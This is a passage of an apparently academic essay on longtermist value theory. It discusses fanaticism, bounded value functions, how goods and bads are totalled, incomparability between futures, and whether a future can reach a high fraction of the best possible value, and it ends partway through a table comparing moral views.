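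*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a fanatic can play one of two independent St Petersburg games, and the second is better because it pays slightly more for the same number of tosses. Whatever the fanatic learns about what the second game will pay, the prize will be finite and so no better than playing the first, and the discovery would change the fanatic's mind. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument therefore rules out fanaticism as well, and can't be a reason to accept it.

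Russell makes a similar point about the idea that distant events should never affect our choices, which Beckstead and Thomas use against timidity. Let *W* be the number of happy lives that a St Petersburg game creates. An extra coin toss determines what two other games, X and Y, create:

| Extra coin | X creates | Y creates | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2*W* − 1 | 2*W* |
| Tails | 2*W* − 1 | 1 | 2*W* |

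On its own, each of these games has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. The St Petersburg game creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so by stochastic dominance it is better than either. If distant events were irrelevant, it would be better to run the St Petersburg game here and copy its result in a distant galaxy than to run X here and Y there. But both plans always create 2*W* lives. So if only the number of happy lives matters, we must give up either stochastic dominance or the idea that distant events are always irrelevant.

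Weaker versions of these principles support fanaticism. In one of them, distant events are irrelevant only when every prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. Russell doubts that we should be confident in the weaker version if the general one is false, since the same intuition supports both. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

He does point out that bounded utility can preserve some of the general principles. One way is to cap the total value of a future, as the capped score does. Gains in one galaxy can then make up for losses in another while the total is below the cap, but distant events can affect what we should do. The alternative is to cap each region's value separately and add the results. Distant events then become irrelevant, but once a galaxy is close to its cap, no improvement there can make up for a large loss elsewhere.

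Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that intuitions against fanaticism conflict, in full generality, with three plausible claims: that betterness never runs in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that there is no best or worst outcome. Someone who caps the score can reject the third claim, because no outcome then counts as better than the benchmark. But they must then treat a future a million times as good as the benchmark as no improvement.

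### Can background uncertainty settle the matter?

Tarsney also uses uncertainty about the rest of the universe to defend many of expected value theory's rankings without assuming the theory. Stochastic dominance alone can't rank option B against common-sense utopia, because common-sense utopia is certain to be better than extinction, but only option B has any chance of reaching the benchmark. Adding the same uncertain amount of value to both can allow stochastic dominance to rank them, as it did in the Indus Valley case.

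The uncertainty has to be wide and have heavy enough tails. A bell curve wouldn't work, because its tails fall too quickly. For a distribution shaped like the Agnesi game, Wilkinson gives a sufficient width of the value of the sure thing divided by the gamble's chance of success. Width here means the distance either side of the middle within which half of the probability lies.

Option B requires a width of 10^−22/10^−5 = 10^−17 of the benchmark, or 100,000 common-sense utopias, and option C requires a width of a billion common-sense utopias. Someone whose uncertainty had this shape and was at least a billion common-sense utopias wide would have to rank both gambles above guaranteed common-sense utopia, even if they rejected expected value theory.

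Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks rational people's uncertainty is great enough to settle many such choices when the chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably when it is much lower. The value of distant events depends on how many planets have life, and our evidence leaves that number extremely uncertain. Someone unsure whether the tails are heavy should still use a heavy-tailed distribution, as with value-efficiency.

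This argument may be weaker for the fraction. MacAskill counts only the difference that life from Earth makes, so uncertainty about aliens doesn't affect it. Uncertainty about the parts of humanity's own future that a decision can't affect would remain, but it might be narrower.

If the chance of success is small enough, the background uncertainty is no longer wide enough for the gamble to dominate. If stochastic dominance is the only principle for ranking gambles, neither option is then better. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because it doesn't make taking the gamble the worse choice.

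### Aiming for a great future

People who aim for mostly-great futures might take similar gambles in practice. Suppose one strategy guarantees a future that scores 0.3. Another concentrates power in a few hands, with a 10% chance of reaching the benchmark (a score of 1) and a 90% chance of a dictatorship that scores 0.05. Only the second strategy could produce a mostly-great future, but its expected score is 0.145, less than half of the first strategy's.

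A reader of *Better Futures* raised this worry with Moorhouse, who found some version of it plausible. He replied that nobody thinks people should always do whatever makes a great future most likely. He described aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, not a replacement for expected value. He also hoped that aiming for great futures and gradually improving ordinary ones would usually involve similar actions, and noted that concentrating power looks bad for both.

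This rule of thumb is most reliable when the tail is so heavy that a few futures are vastly better than the rest. If value follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, mostly-great futures contain only 2% of expected value. A strategy that doubled their probability but made all other futures 3% worse would reduce expected value. If the tail index is 1.1, mostly-great futures contain about 46% of expected value, and the same strategy would be excellent.

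But then maximizing expected value can require taking a long shot. Moorhouse is sympathetic to this objection too. He answers, as he and MacAskill did about gambling between eutopia and extinction, that the better prospect may be the wrong one to choose. Beckstead and Thomas also leave open whether we should always choose the better prospect, though they think we often should.

This answer works best when a gamble puts other people in danger. It helps less in Dyson's Wager, where a donor is free to fund either project and neither choice seems to violate anyone's rights. Someone who thinks the donor should still buy the mosquito nets needs a different explanation, and may have to reject the ranking itself.

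## Does an upper limit on value make high fractions easy to reach?

A low enough limit on value lets a society in a single solar system come close to the best possible score. But many views with an upper limit still make high scores rare, either because the limit applies to more than humanity's own future or because a little suffering can cancel an enormous amount of good.

### From welfare to value

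In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi describe a simple kind of bounded view. Add up everyone's welfare to get a total, *W*, and let the value of the outcome be f(*W*), where f is a curve that always rises but never passes some limit. Their example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is steep near zero and almost flat further out. A curve that is easier to calculate with is

f(*W*) = *W*/(*W* + *h*),

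where the limit is 1 and *h* is the halfway point, the amount of welfare that gives half of that value.

Suppose welfare is measured in common-sense utopias and the best future contains 10^22 of them, one for each reachable star system. If *h* is 0.25, a single common-sense utopia has a value of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the best future has a value of almost exactly 1, so common-sense utopia scores 0.8, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration. It would still score 0.8 if the best future contained a billion times as much welfare, so a heavy tail in welfare no longer makes the benchmark unstable. A low limit also rules out gambling a common-sense utopia on a small chance of a far better future, which is a common reason for adopting such a limit.

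MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless argue in their essay for Forethought that most bounded views are "fussy" and make mostly-great futures very unlikely.

### A limit on the whole universe

They think the most natural limit applies to the value of the entire universe, including any aliens. If *R* is the welfare that exists whatever humanity does, and *B* is the welfare in humanity's best future, then a future with welfare *x* scores

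(f(*R* + *x*) − f(*R*)) / (f(*R* + *B*) − f(*R*)).

Suppose *B* is 100 and the halfway point is 1. A future with a tenth of the best one's welfare scores 0.92 if the rest of the universe is empty, but 0.10 if the rest contains 10,000 units of welfare. In the second case, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is nearly straight over that range, so each unit of welfare adds about as much value as the last. The view is then approximately linear, and common-sense utopia again scores close to 0.

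This result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that each extra unit of welfare halves the remaining distance to the limit, so that f(*W*) = 1 − 2^(−*W*). The future with a tenth of the welfare then scores 0.999 whether the universe is empty or full, because its ten units close 99.9% of the remaining distance either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that curves are approximately straight over small changes, but a change that is small compared with the universe's total welfare must also be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends.

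The tanh curve behaves nearly the same way when total welfare is large and positive. But when the total is large and negative, each extra unit of welfare is worth more than the one before. If the curve bends equally fast on both sides and the rest of the universe has a total of −10,000, the score of the same future falls from 0.999 to about 10^−27. Whether humanity could easily achieve most of its potential would then depend on the welfare of distant aliens.

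MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that nobody would choose a limit for the whole universe that a single solar system could nearly reach. If the distance to the limit halved every 10,000 units instead of every unit, the future with a tenth of the welfare would score 0.10. This reply seems reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about how large the limit should be, which the size of the universe doesn't determine.

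In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove related results for other views on which the value of a population isn't just a sum over its members. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1 each. Someone who cares about average welfare would rather raise them all to 2 than add any number of new people at 1.5. But on a conservative estimate, 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If we include them and their welfare averages 0, adding a trillion people at 1.5 raises the average 150 times as much as doubling the welfare of the ten billion. With a large enough background population, caring about the average is therefore much like caring about a total.

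Past animals may be too few to have this effect on choices about the far future, which could contain 10^52 lives by one of Bostrom's estimates. There could be enough aliens. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we can reach, so if civilisations are scattered throughout it, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. They are much less confident about this than about the number of past animals. If humanity is alone, a low limit on the value of the whole universe could still make high scores easy to reach.

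### A limit on the difference humanity makes

A limit that covers only the difference humanity makes would avoid any dependence on aliens. But it conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle at work in the Indus Valley case. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example that shows the problem. With one of their amounts filled in, the total value of the world depends on a coin toss as follows:

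| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Suppose a coin flip determines whether the future would have a value of 0 (heads) or 10 (tails) if we did nothing. Option A leads to 10 on heads and 20 on tails, while option B leads to 25 on heads and 10 on tails. B is better by stochastic dominance, since it gives equal chances of 10 and 25 rather than 10 and 20. But A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes a difference of 25 on heads and 0 on tails. If the value of a difference *d* is *d*/(*d* + 10), A scores 0.5 and B scores about 0.36. Replacing the 25 with a billion wouldn't reverse this, because the value of a difference is always below 1, so a 50% chance of making one always scores below 0.5.

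The curve causes the problem here, not the focus on differences. Someone who maximizes the expected difference without applying the curve gets 10 from A and 12.5 from B, and correctly chooses B. So MacAskill can define value as the difference that life from Earth makes and still respect stochastic dominance, as long as he doesn't also apply a curve to that difference.

Greaves and colleagues also show that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make can defeat their shared aims. Two civilisations might each choose between a safe project worth 1.9 and a risky one with equal chances of being worth 0 or 4. The risks are linked so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. If each civilisation values a difference of *d* at *d*/(*d* + 2), the safe project has an expected value of 0.49 and the risky one 0.33. Both therefore choose the safe project and create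 3.8 units between them, although they would have been certain to create 4 if both had chosen the risky one.

Another restriction is to count only what is in our causal future, the region our actions can affect, and ignore the past and the unreachable parts of space. Tarsney and Thomas object that people who share the same values but act at different times would then work against each other. In their example, two people each want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. The first can create either someone with a welfare of 0 who dies before the second person acts, or someone with a welfare of −1 who lives later. The second then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6.

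If the first person creates the life at 0, the second can ignore it, and so creates one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the first creates the life at −1, the second dilutes it by creating three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. The first person therefore creates the miserable life, even though the life at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have averaged 3.75.

### Adding up goods and bads

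Even if we accept a low limit on humanity's difference, we have to decide how bad things count against it. Let *g* be the total amount of good in a future and *b* the total amount of bad, in units such that one cancels the other on a small scale. There are two ways to apply the curve:

- Joint totals subtract first and then apply the curve: f(*g* − *b*).
- Separate totals apply the curve to each and then combine them: f(*g*) + f(−*b*). If the curve treats goods and bads symmetrically, this is f(*g*) − f(*b*).

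The table gives scores for both methods, with a halfway point of 0.25 common-sense utopias and the same limit for goods and bads. A bad star system contains as much bad as a common-sense utopia contains good.

| Future | Separate totals | Joint totals |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia in which 0.1% of resources go to bads | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same society around every reachable star | about 0 | about 1 |
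| Every reachable star system good except for one bad one | 0.2 | about 1 |
| A million good galaxies and a million bad ones | 0 | 0 |
| The same galaxies plus one common-sense utopia | about 0 | 0.8 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate totals more natural, and the third row is their main reason for calling that approach fussy. Once goods are near their limit, adding more contributes almost nothing, but the first solar system's worth of bads subtracts as much value as common-sense utopia contains, so one bad part in 10^22 is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. For scale, one part in 10^22 of the world's wealth (about $400 trillion) is roughly four millionths of a cent.

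The second row suggests that separate totals are less plausible than MacAskill and Moorhouse think. That future has 10^22 times as many people as the first, living exactly as well and with the same small share of suffering. Yet the score falls from 0.80 to almost 0, because the bads also reach their limit and cancel the goods. Few people who consider the first society a near-triumph would think that copying it was a catastrophe.

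The last two rows show a problem with joint totals that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "scale tipping". A vast future in which good and bad cancel out is as bad as extinction, but adding one solar system makes it mostly great. If the halfway point were slightly lower, the same addition would make it near-best.

A supporter of joint totals might answer that the extra solar system adds as much welfare there as it would in an empty universe, where it seemed reasonable to call it a great success. Such a close balance is also very unlikely, since two million galaxies contain around 10^18 star systems. But a similar jump can happen without a coincidence in the facts. Suppose that 99% of a universe-wide civilisation is good and 1% is bad. If one unit of bad cancels 98 units of good, the total is far above zero and the score is close to 1. If it cancels 100 units, the total is far below zero and the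 future is close to the worst possible. The score of a large, mixed future on joint totals can therefore depend almost entirely on how much good it takes to offset one unit of bad, which people find very hard to judge.

### Does badness have a limit too?

MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness has no limit. They imagine "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of our solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A technology could prevent this by painlessly ending civilisation, but it might instead make the inferno ten times as large. If an inferno ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of enlarging the inferno is below 10%. If badness instead levels off as quickly as goodness does in the examples above, the technology is worth using even when that chance is 80%.

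Most people would probably reject the second answer. But if the lower limit is removed and the upper one stays, a future that devotes all 10^22 reachable star systems to suffering would be roughly 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Even the best future is hardly better than common-sense utopia on this view, so MacAskill and Assadi conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome is more than about 1 in 10^22. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an exception for people who think that aliens would otherwise settle the same space and be even more likely to create such a future.

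One compromise would be to set the lower limit on value further from zero than the upper limit. If the worst futures are ten times as bad as the best are good, and all other surviving futures are near-best, survival is bad in expectation only if the chance of a near-worst future is above about 9%. But beyond some point, making a hell larger would still barely lower its value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that high scores are easy to reach only if the value of the difference humanity makes has a low upper limit and goods and bads are totalled together. They think few of the possible views meet both conditions, so they consider it unlikely that the correct view is easygoing. But counting views shows little about how plausible each one is. Their case depends on the objections to views that meet both conditions, and the alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept.

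### How much depends on where the curve bends?

MacAskill and Assadi point out that for nearly every surviving future to be close to the best, the limit must be low enough for most of those futures to approach it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world were close to the limit, the future could add very little, and its huge size would no longer be a reason to give it priority.

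They call this range relatively small, but it may be wide enough for the view to be workable. About 10^11 humans have lived so far. A common-sense utopia that lasted a billion years, with people living a century each, would contain 10^18 people. The limit could therefore be far above the value of everything humans have experienced so far, yet low enough for a civilization in a single solar system to reach.

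The next table covers limits above that range. It shows what happens as the halfway point rises, assuming no star system can do better than common-sense utopia and nothing bad happens.

| Halfway point, in common-sense utopias | Score of common-sense utopia | Score of an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way | Share of reachable resources needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | about 1 | a quarter of one star system |
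| 10^6 | 10^−6 | about 1 | a million star systems |
| 10^20 | 10^−20 | 5 × 10^−9 | 1% |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^−22 | 10^−10 | 33% |
| No limit | 10^−22 | 5 × 10^−11 | 50% |

With a halfway point of 10^20, common-sense utopia scores almost nothing, but a civilisation needs to use only 1% of the reachable resources well to be mostly great. When goods and bads are totalled separately, a mostly-great future can devote almost 1% of its resources to bads, compared with less than one part in 10^22 when the halfway point was 0.25. Common-sense utopias around every star, with 0.1% of bads, now score 0.91 instead of about 0.

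MacAskill and Moorhouse consider higher limits in a footnote. They object that the higher the limit, the more the view resembles a linear one, and that a high limit doesn't fit people's intuitions about common-sense utopia. The second objection is correct. The first is true only when the halfway point approaches the total that humanity could achieve. In the table, a large civilisation could reach a high score with modest effort across a wide range of lower halfway points.

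Nobody seems to have defended a specific limit in this range. This may be because people usually propose limits to avoid ranking extreme long shots above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and a limit in this range would not prevent that. A moderate limit would appeal mainly to people who accept such gambles but want to avoid the paradoxes of unlimited value.

The limit would also be moderate only by luck. If humanity could reach only the Milky Way, which has about 5 × 10^11 star systems, a halfway point of 10^20 systems would be far out of reach and the view would be practically linear. Whether a limit makes high scores easy to reach therefore depends on how much of the universe we can settle, which has nothing to do with how good any particular society is.

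### Many limits instead of one

More recent proposals offer a reason for the limit. *Eigenism* (2026) measures what is good for a community by the connections between its members, and extra people add less because they overlap with those already there. If *M* barely happy strangers join a community of *N* people, their total contribution is proportional to *M*/(*N* + *M*), which never exceeds 1. The contribution reaches half its limit when *M* equals *N*, so nobody has to choose the halfway point by hand. But a limit that depends on which community came first is hard to use for judging the future impartially.

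Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, starts from the idea that endless copies of one excellent life would be worse than a wide variety of excellent lives. It limits how much value each kind of experience can contribute. An experience adds value to its own kind and to very similar kinds, but further copies add less and less. The view totals goods and bads separately within each kind, applies a curve such as *x*/(*x* + 1) to each total, and adds up the results.

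The draft's toy example has nine kinds of experience, so the limit is 9. A future that repeats a single life can affect at most six of them, however many copies there are, so it can never score more than about 0.67. MacAskill thinks a realistic version would need at least trillions of trillions of kinds, each with only a tiny effect on others. A future full of identical lives would then score almost 0 if other futures could fill most of the kinds.

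So value has an upper limit on this view, but high scores are hard to reach. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that eutopia would be "a very narrow target". A future could contain only joyful and varied lives and still achieve just a small fraction of the possible value if those lives all resembled human lives, because most possible kinds of good experience are unlike anything in a human life.

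Having many limits also makes separate totals less severe. If all the suffering in a future belonged to one in a thousand of the possible kinds, it could remove at most 0.1% of the maximum value, so a single bad solar system couldn't cancel a universe of good ones. But once a kind of suffering is near its limit, adding more barely reduces the future's value, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against the view. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that, under this view, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat an M&M, if other people had already saturated those kinds of bliss and torment.

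Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises the same dilemma. A limit on how much suffering can count could make a billion tortured lives as bad as a trillion, but without a limit, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision. The essay concludes that theorists shouldn't try to calculate the value of futures, because people learn what is worth wanting only by living in different ways. This conclusion would rule out both the linear and the bounded measure.

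MacAskill's partial answer is to make the curve nearly straight until there are enormous numbers of similar experiences. One function he suggests is *x*/(1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*). With *k* = 10, it is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when *x* is half of the limit. Additional suffering would then count for little only on a scale far outside ordinary experience.

But a later bend also weakens the case for variety. MacAskill considers a version in which a kind gets halfway to its limit only after 10^36 copies. If each person counted as one copy, common-sense utopias around every reachable star would hold only 10^33 at a time, so value would still grow almost linearly even if everyone were identical. The 10^38 simulated people that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support would be well past the bend. The same future of identical lives could therefore be close to the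 best or far from it, depending on where the bend is placed, and nobody knows how to choose that point.

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, it may already contain infinitely many experiences of every kind, so every limit on value might already have been reached. MacAskill accepts in his draft that we may live in such a world, and he leans towards treating any further gain as infinitesimal but still real. If such gains count for nothing, humanity's best future is no better than its extinction, and calculating a fraction would mean dividing by zero.

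## What if some futures cannot be compared?

If some futures cannot be compared, there may be no gamble between the benchmark and extinction that is exactly as good as a given future, so that future may have no single score. MacAskill and Moorhouse set this possibility aside in their essay for Forethought. They leave it to further work to determine how common incomparability is and how it would affect their argument.

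### The small-improvement argument

Let Culture be the future with many distinct cultures, and Bliss the one with simpler minds in lasting bliss. Suppose you think about them for a long time and conclude that neither is better.

Culture and Bliss might be equally good. To test this, imagine Culture+, which is the same as Culture except that nobody ever gets a headache. Culture+ is clearly better than Culture, so if Culture and Bliss were equally good, Culture+ would also be better than Bliss. But it seems strange that curing headaches could decide between two such different futures. If it doesn't, Culture and Bliss are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

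The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument about a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the reply that one option may be better, but we don't know enough to tell which. If that is true of Culture and Bliss, both have ordinary scores that we haven't found yet. Other philosophers argue that the logic of words like "better" rules out incomparability.

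### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Philosophers who think the problem isn't ignorance explain it in three main ways. The simplest, which we can call strict incomparability, is that the two futures stand in no positive value relation, such as "better than" or "equally good".

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument, applied to futures, starts from a version of Bliss made worse in tiny steps until only one mildly contented mind is left. That future is clearly worse than Culture, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that when two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them stop being comparable. Each step back up to Bliss is such a change, so Bliss must also be comparable with Culture. Since neither is better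 and they aren't equal, they must be on a par. The premise about small changes is the weak point, because it resembles the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, which sounds right for each grain but can't be right for all of them.

Broome thinks these are just cases of vagueness. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help, because "bald" has no exact boundary. We could make the word exact in many ways, which philosophers call sharpenings. Similarly, some sharpenings of "better" might rank Culture above Bliss, while others do the reverse.

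His original argument relied on a "collapsing principle": if Culture is definitely not better than Bliss, but it isn't definitely false that Bliss is better than Culture, then Bliss is definitely better. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample. When he plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large, and it isn't.

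In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts the counterexample but still defends the vagueness view. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends that view, without using the principle.

Broome now relies on a puzzle about choices. Suppose a civilisation turns down Bliss+, a slightly improved Bliss, for Culture, and later gives up Culture for Bliss. It ends up with Bliss when it could have had Bliss+. If the comparisons are vague, every sharpening ranks either Bliss+ above Culture or Culture above Bliss. So one of the two choices was definitely a mistake, even if nothing determines which.

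Chang disagrees, and thinks people can reasonably change direction in such cases, even if they lose something by doing so. She also points out that we can settle whether a borderline man is bald by deciding where baldness starts, but we can't settle which of two careers is better just by deciding that one is. Her objection seems at least as strong for whole futures, since few people would think we could make Bliss better than Culture by defining "better" more precisely.

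These explanations have different implications for a score:

- If the comparison is vague, each sharpening gives Culture a score. Culture definitely has some score, but there may be no number that is definitely its score.
- If the futures are on a par, there is no hidden number to find. Rabinowicz suggests, also in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. A range of scores would then cover the preferences that are reasonable.
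- If the futures are strictly incomparable, Rabinowicz thinks people ought to have no preference between them and not even be indifferent. A range could still record which comparisons hold, but no number within it would describe an attitude that anyone should have.

### No single best future

If Culture+ and Bliss+ are incomparable and nothing is better than either, there is no single best future. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every other from one that is merely not worse than any other. There may be many futures of the second kind and none of the first, in which case "the best future" would not refer to anything.

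Setting the benchmark at the 99.99th percentile doesn't help, because a percentile requires people to put all futures in order first.

We also can't give every unbeaten future a score of 1. Culture is slightly worse than Culture+, so it must score less than 1. Bliss+, with a score of 1, would then count as better than Culture. But the small improvement in Bliss+ doesn't settle that comparison, just as curing headaches didn't.

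As Rabinowicz explains in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, giving each item one number can't represent incomparable items, but giving each a list of numbers might.

### From a score to a range

The standard solution is to use a set of value functions instead of one. One gamble is then at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set. If its expected value is higher on one function and lower on another, the two gambles are incomparable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists for any ranking of gambles that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness.

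Suppose there are two functions and three possible futures, and each function gives extinction 0 and its own favourite future 1:

| Future | First function | Second function | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

No two of the three futures can be compared, so no future is better than any of them. None is near-best on both functions, and only Z is mostly great on both. X is the best possible future on one function but is not mostly great on the other.

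How rare mostly-great futures are now depends on whether a future must be mostly great on one function or on both. Suppose half of all surviving futures are like X and half are like Y. On either function, half of them are mostly great, so neither function is "fussy" in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, but no future is mostly great on both. If "better" is vague, it is definitely true that half of the futures are mostly great, but no particular future is definitely mostly great. The average score is 0.7 on both functions, so it is exact even though no individual future's score is.

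In the table above, each function has its own benchmark. We could instead choose one future as the benchmark for both functions, but the choice would change the results:

| Benchmark | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each function's own best | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 |
| X | 1 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 1.75 |
| Y | 0.4 to 2.5 | 1 | 0.7 to 1.75 |
| Z | 0.57 to 1.43 | 0.57 to 1.43 | 1 |

All three futures are mostly great on both functions if Z is the benchmark, but Y is not mostly great on both if X is the benchmark. Since no future beats any of the three, there is no obvious reason to choose one of them as the benchmark. Measuring each function against its own best future avoids an arbitrary choice, but then a future's scores are not relative to any single alternative.

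The top of a range is also less reliable than the bottom. Dubra and colleagues show that different sets of functions can represent the same ranking. For example, adding a weighted average of two functions to the set doesn't change the ranking, but it can raise the top of a range. The equal average of the two functions above gives X, Y and Z 0.7 each. If we scale that average so that its best future scores 1, all three score 1, and Z's range grows from exactly 0.7 to between 0.7 and 1. Adding averages never lowers the bottom of a range, so it can't change whether a future is mostly great on every function.

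### What the repair implies about gambles

Using a set of functions also settles a disputed question about risk. Suppose a fair coin decides which future two plans lead to:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | Culture+ | Bliss+ |
| Second plan | Bliss | Culture |

The repair implies that the first plan is better, even though the two plans' outcomes are incomparable however the coin lands. Both plans give an even chance of each kind of future, but the first gives a slightly better version of each, so it has a higher expected value on every function.

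The philosopher Caspar Hare, who raised the problem, also favours the improved options. Rabinowicz agrees when the outcomes are on a par. He argues that there is a stronger case for the first plan than for the second on any reasonable ranking of the four futures.

If the outcomes are strictly incomparable, two principles that seem true conflict. One is that swapping the outcomes of heads and tails doesn't change a plan's value. The other is that two plans are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable however the coin lands. Rabinowicz says he doesn't know how to resolve the conflict. A set of value functions therefore fits parity and vagueness better than it fits strict incomparability.

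### Ratios without complete comparability

Even if some pairs of things cannot be compared, one thing can still be exactly twice as good as another. The philosopher Erik Carlson proved that some incomplete rankings allow measurement on a ratio scale, a result that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite in their essay for Forethought. His method resembles measuring length by laying rods end to end, and it doesn't use gambles.

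For the result to hold, there must be a way to combine the things we want to measure, such as putting two societies in separate galaxies. Adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison must also not change the verdict. Finally, no difference in value can be infinitely larger than another, so enough copies of a smaller good add up to more than a larger one.

Suppose each future contains some cultural value and some bliss, and we can't say how much culture a unit of bliss is worth. Future P has 4 units of culture and 1 of bliss. A future made of two copies of P has 8 and 2, so P is half as good as that future. Future R has 1 unit of culture and 4 of bliss. That is a quarter of P's culture and four times P's bliss, so no single ratio relates R's value to P's.

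Carlson's theorem therefore allows some exact fractions, but only between futures whose goods are in the same proportions, so it can't give every future a single score. The condition about adding the same thing to both sides is also controversial. If variety matters, a copy of Bliss might add a lot to a future that has none and hardly anything to one that already has a million.

The ban on infinite differences is easier to give up. *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability* (Carlson, 2011) extends the theory to goods that are infinitely better than others.

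### How wide could the ranges be?

The width of a range depends on how precisely we can compare different kinds of good. Suppose value grows in proportion to resources, and people can use them to support either human-like societies or minds that feel only bliss. You are sure that both are valuable. But the most you can say is that the blissful use is between a thousandth as good and a thousand times as good as the human-like one. (Doubt about whether bliss is all that matters would be a separate problem.)

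A future that devotes everything to human-like societies then scores between 0.001 and 1, and so does one that devotes everything to blissful minds. If you could establish that neither future is more than twice as valuable as the other, both would score between 0.5 and 1.

A factor of two might be realistic for two human societies with different customs, but it is much harder to justify for beings that are nothing like us. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that different accounts of well-being mostly support the same ways of helping people today, because money, health and education are useful for almost anything. A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds could create happiness without friendship or knowledge, or achievement with little happiness. We would then have to compare goods that have almost always come together.

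Such wide ranges also change what it means for value to be heavy-tailed. One use of resources may be a thousand times as good as another at one end of your range but only a thousandth as good at the opposite end, so neither is definitely better.

In this example, dividing the resources evenly would score at least 0.5005 on every function, so the divided future would be mostly great on all of them. This works only because there are two ideals. With three equally different ideals, the highest score that any future could reach on every function is about 0.33, and with ten it is about 0.1. The more kinds of good we can't compare, the harder it is for any future to be mostly great on every function, even if nobody makes a mistake.

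A low upper limit on value would make it much easier to score well on every function at once. If each function levelled off once its highest-scoring use of resources filled a few star systems, a civilisation could give a galaxy to each of the ten ideals and score close to 1 on every function.

### Is a very wide range still informative?

We can conclude little more from a range of 0.001 to 1 than that a future is better than extinction. Comparing the ranges of two futures can also be misleading. Suppose one future scores 0.2 on one function and 0.9 on another, while a second future scores 0.3 and 1. Their ranges overlap, but the second future is better on both functions, so the two are comparable. To rank futures, we need to know which function gives each score.

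With that information, even very wide ranges can support a definite conclusion. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that surviving futures use 70% of their resources for human-like societies and waste the rest. They score 0.7 if human-like societies are a thousand times as good as blissful minds, and 0.0007 if the reverse is true. Compare two projects:

- The first removes the whole risk of extinction. It gains 0.14 on the function that favours human-like societies and 0.00014 on the other.
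- The second leaves the risk unchanged but puts the wasted 30% to use, with 20% for human-like societies and 10% for blissful minds. It gains about 0.16 and 0.08.

The second project does more good under both functions, and under every function between them, even though a surviving future could score almost anything from 0 to 0.7.

But if the second project gave all the resources to blissful minds, it would gain about 0.8 on one function and lose about 0.56 on the other. It would then be incomparable with removing the risk of extinction, and with doing nothing.

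## Can fractions be averaged across moral theories?

You can average fractions across moral theories, but only after deciding how much is at stake on each theory, which you can't learn from the fractions themselves. Few people are sure which moral theory is right, so they may want a single score to act on, even if they are confident that one of the theories is correct and know the exact score each would give a future.

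### The simple average

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person who gives equal credence (degree of confidence) to three utilitarian views. Value has no upper or lower limit on the first view and has both on the second. On the third, it has only an upper limit, so a future can be bad without limit.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
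|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
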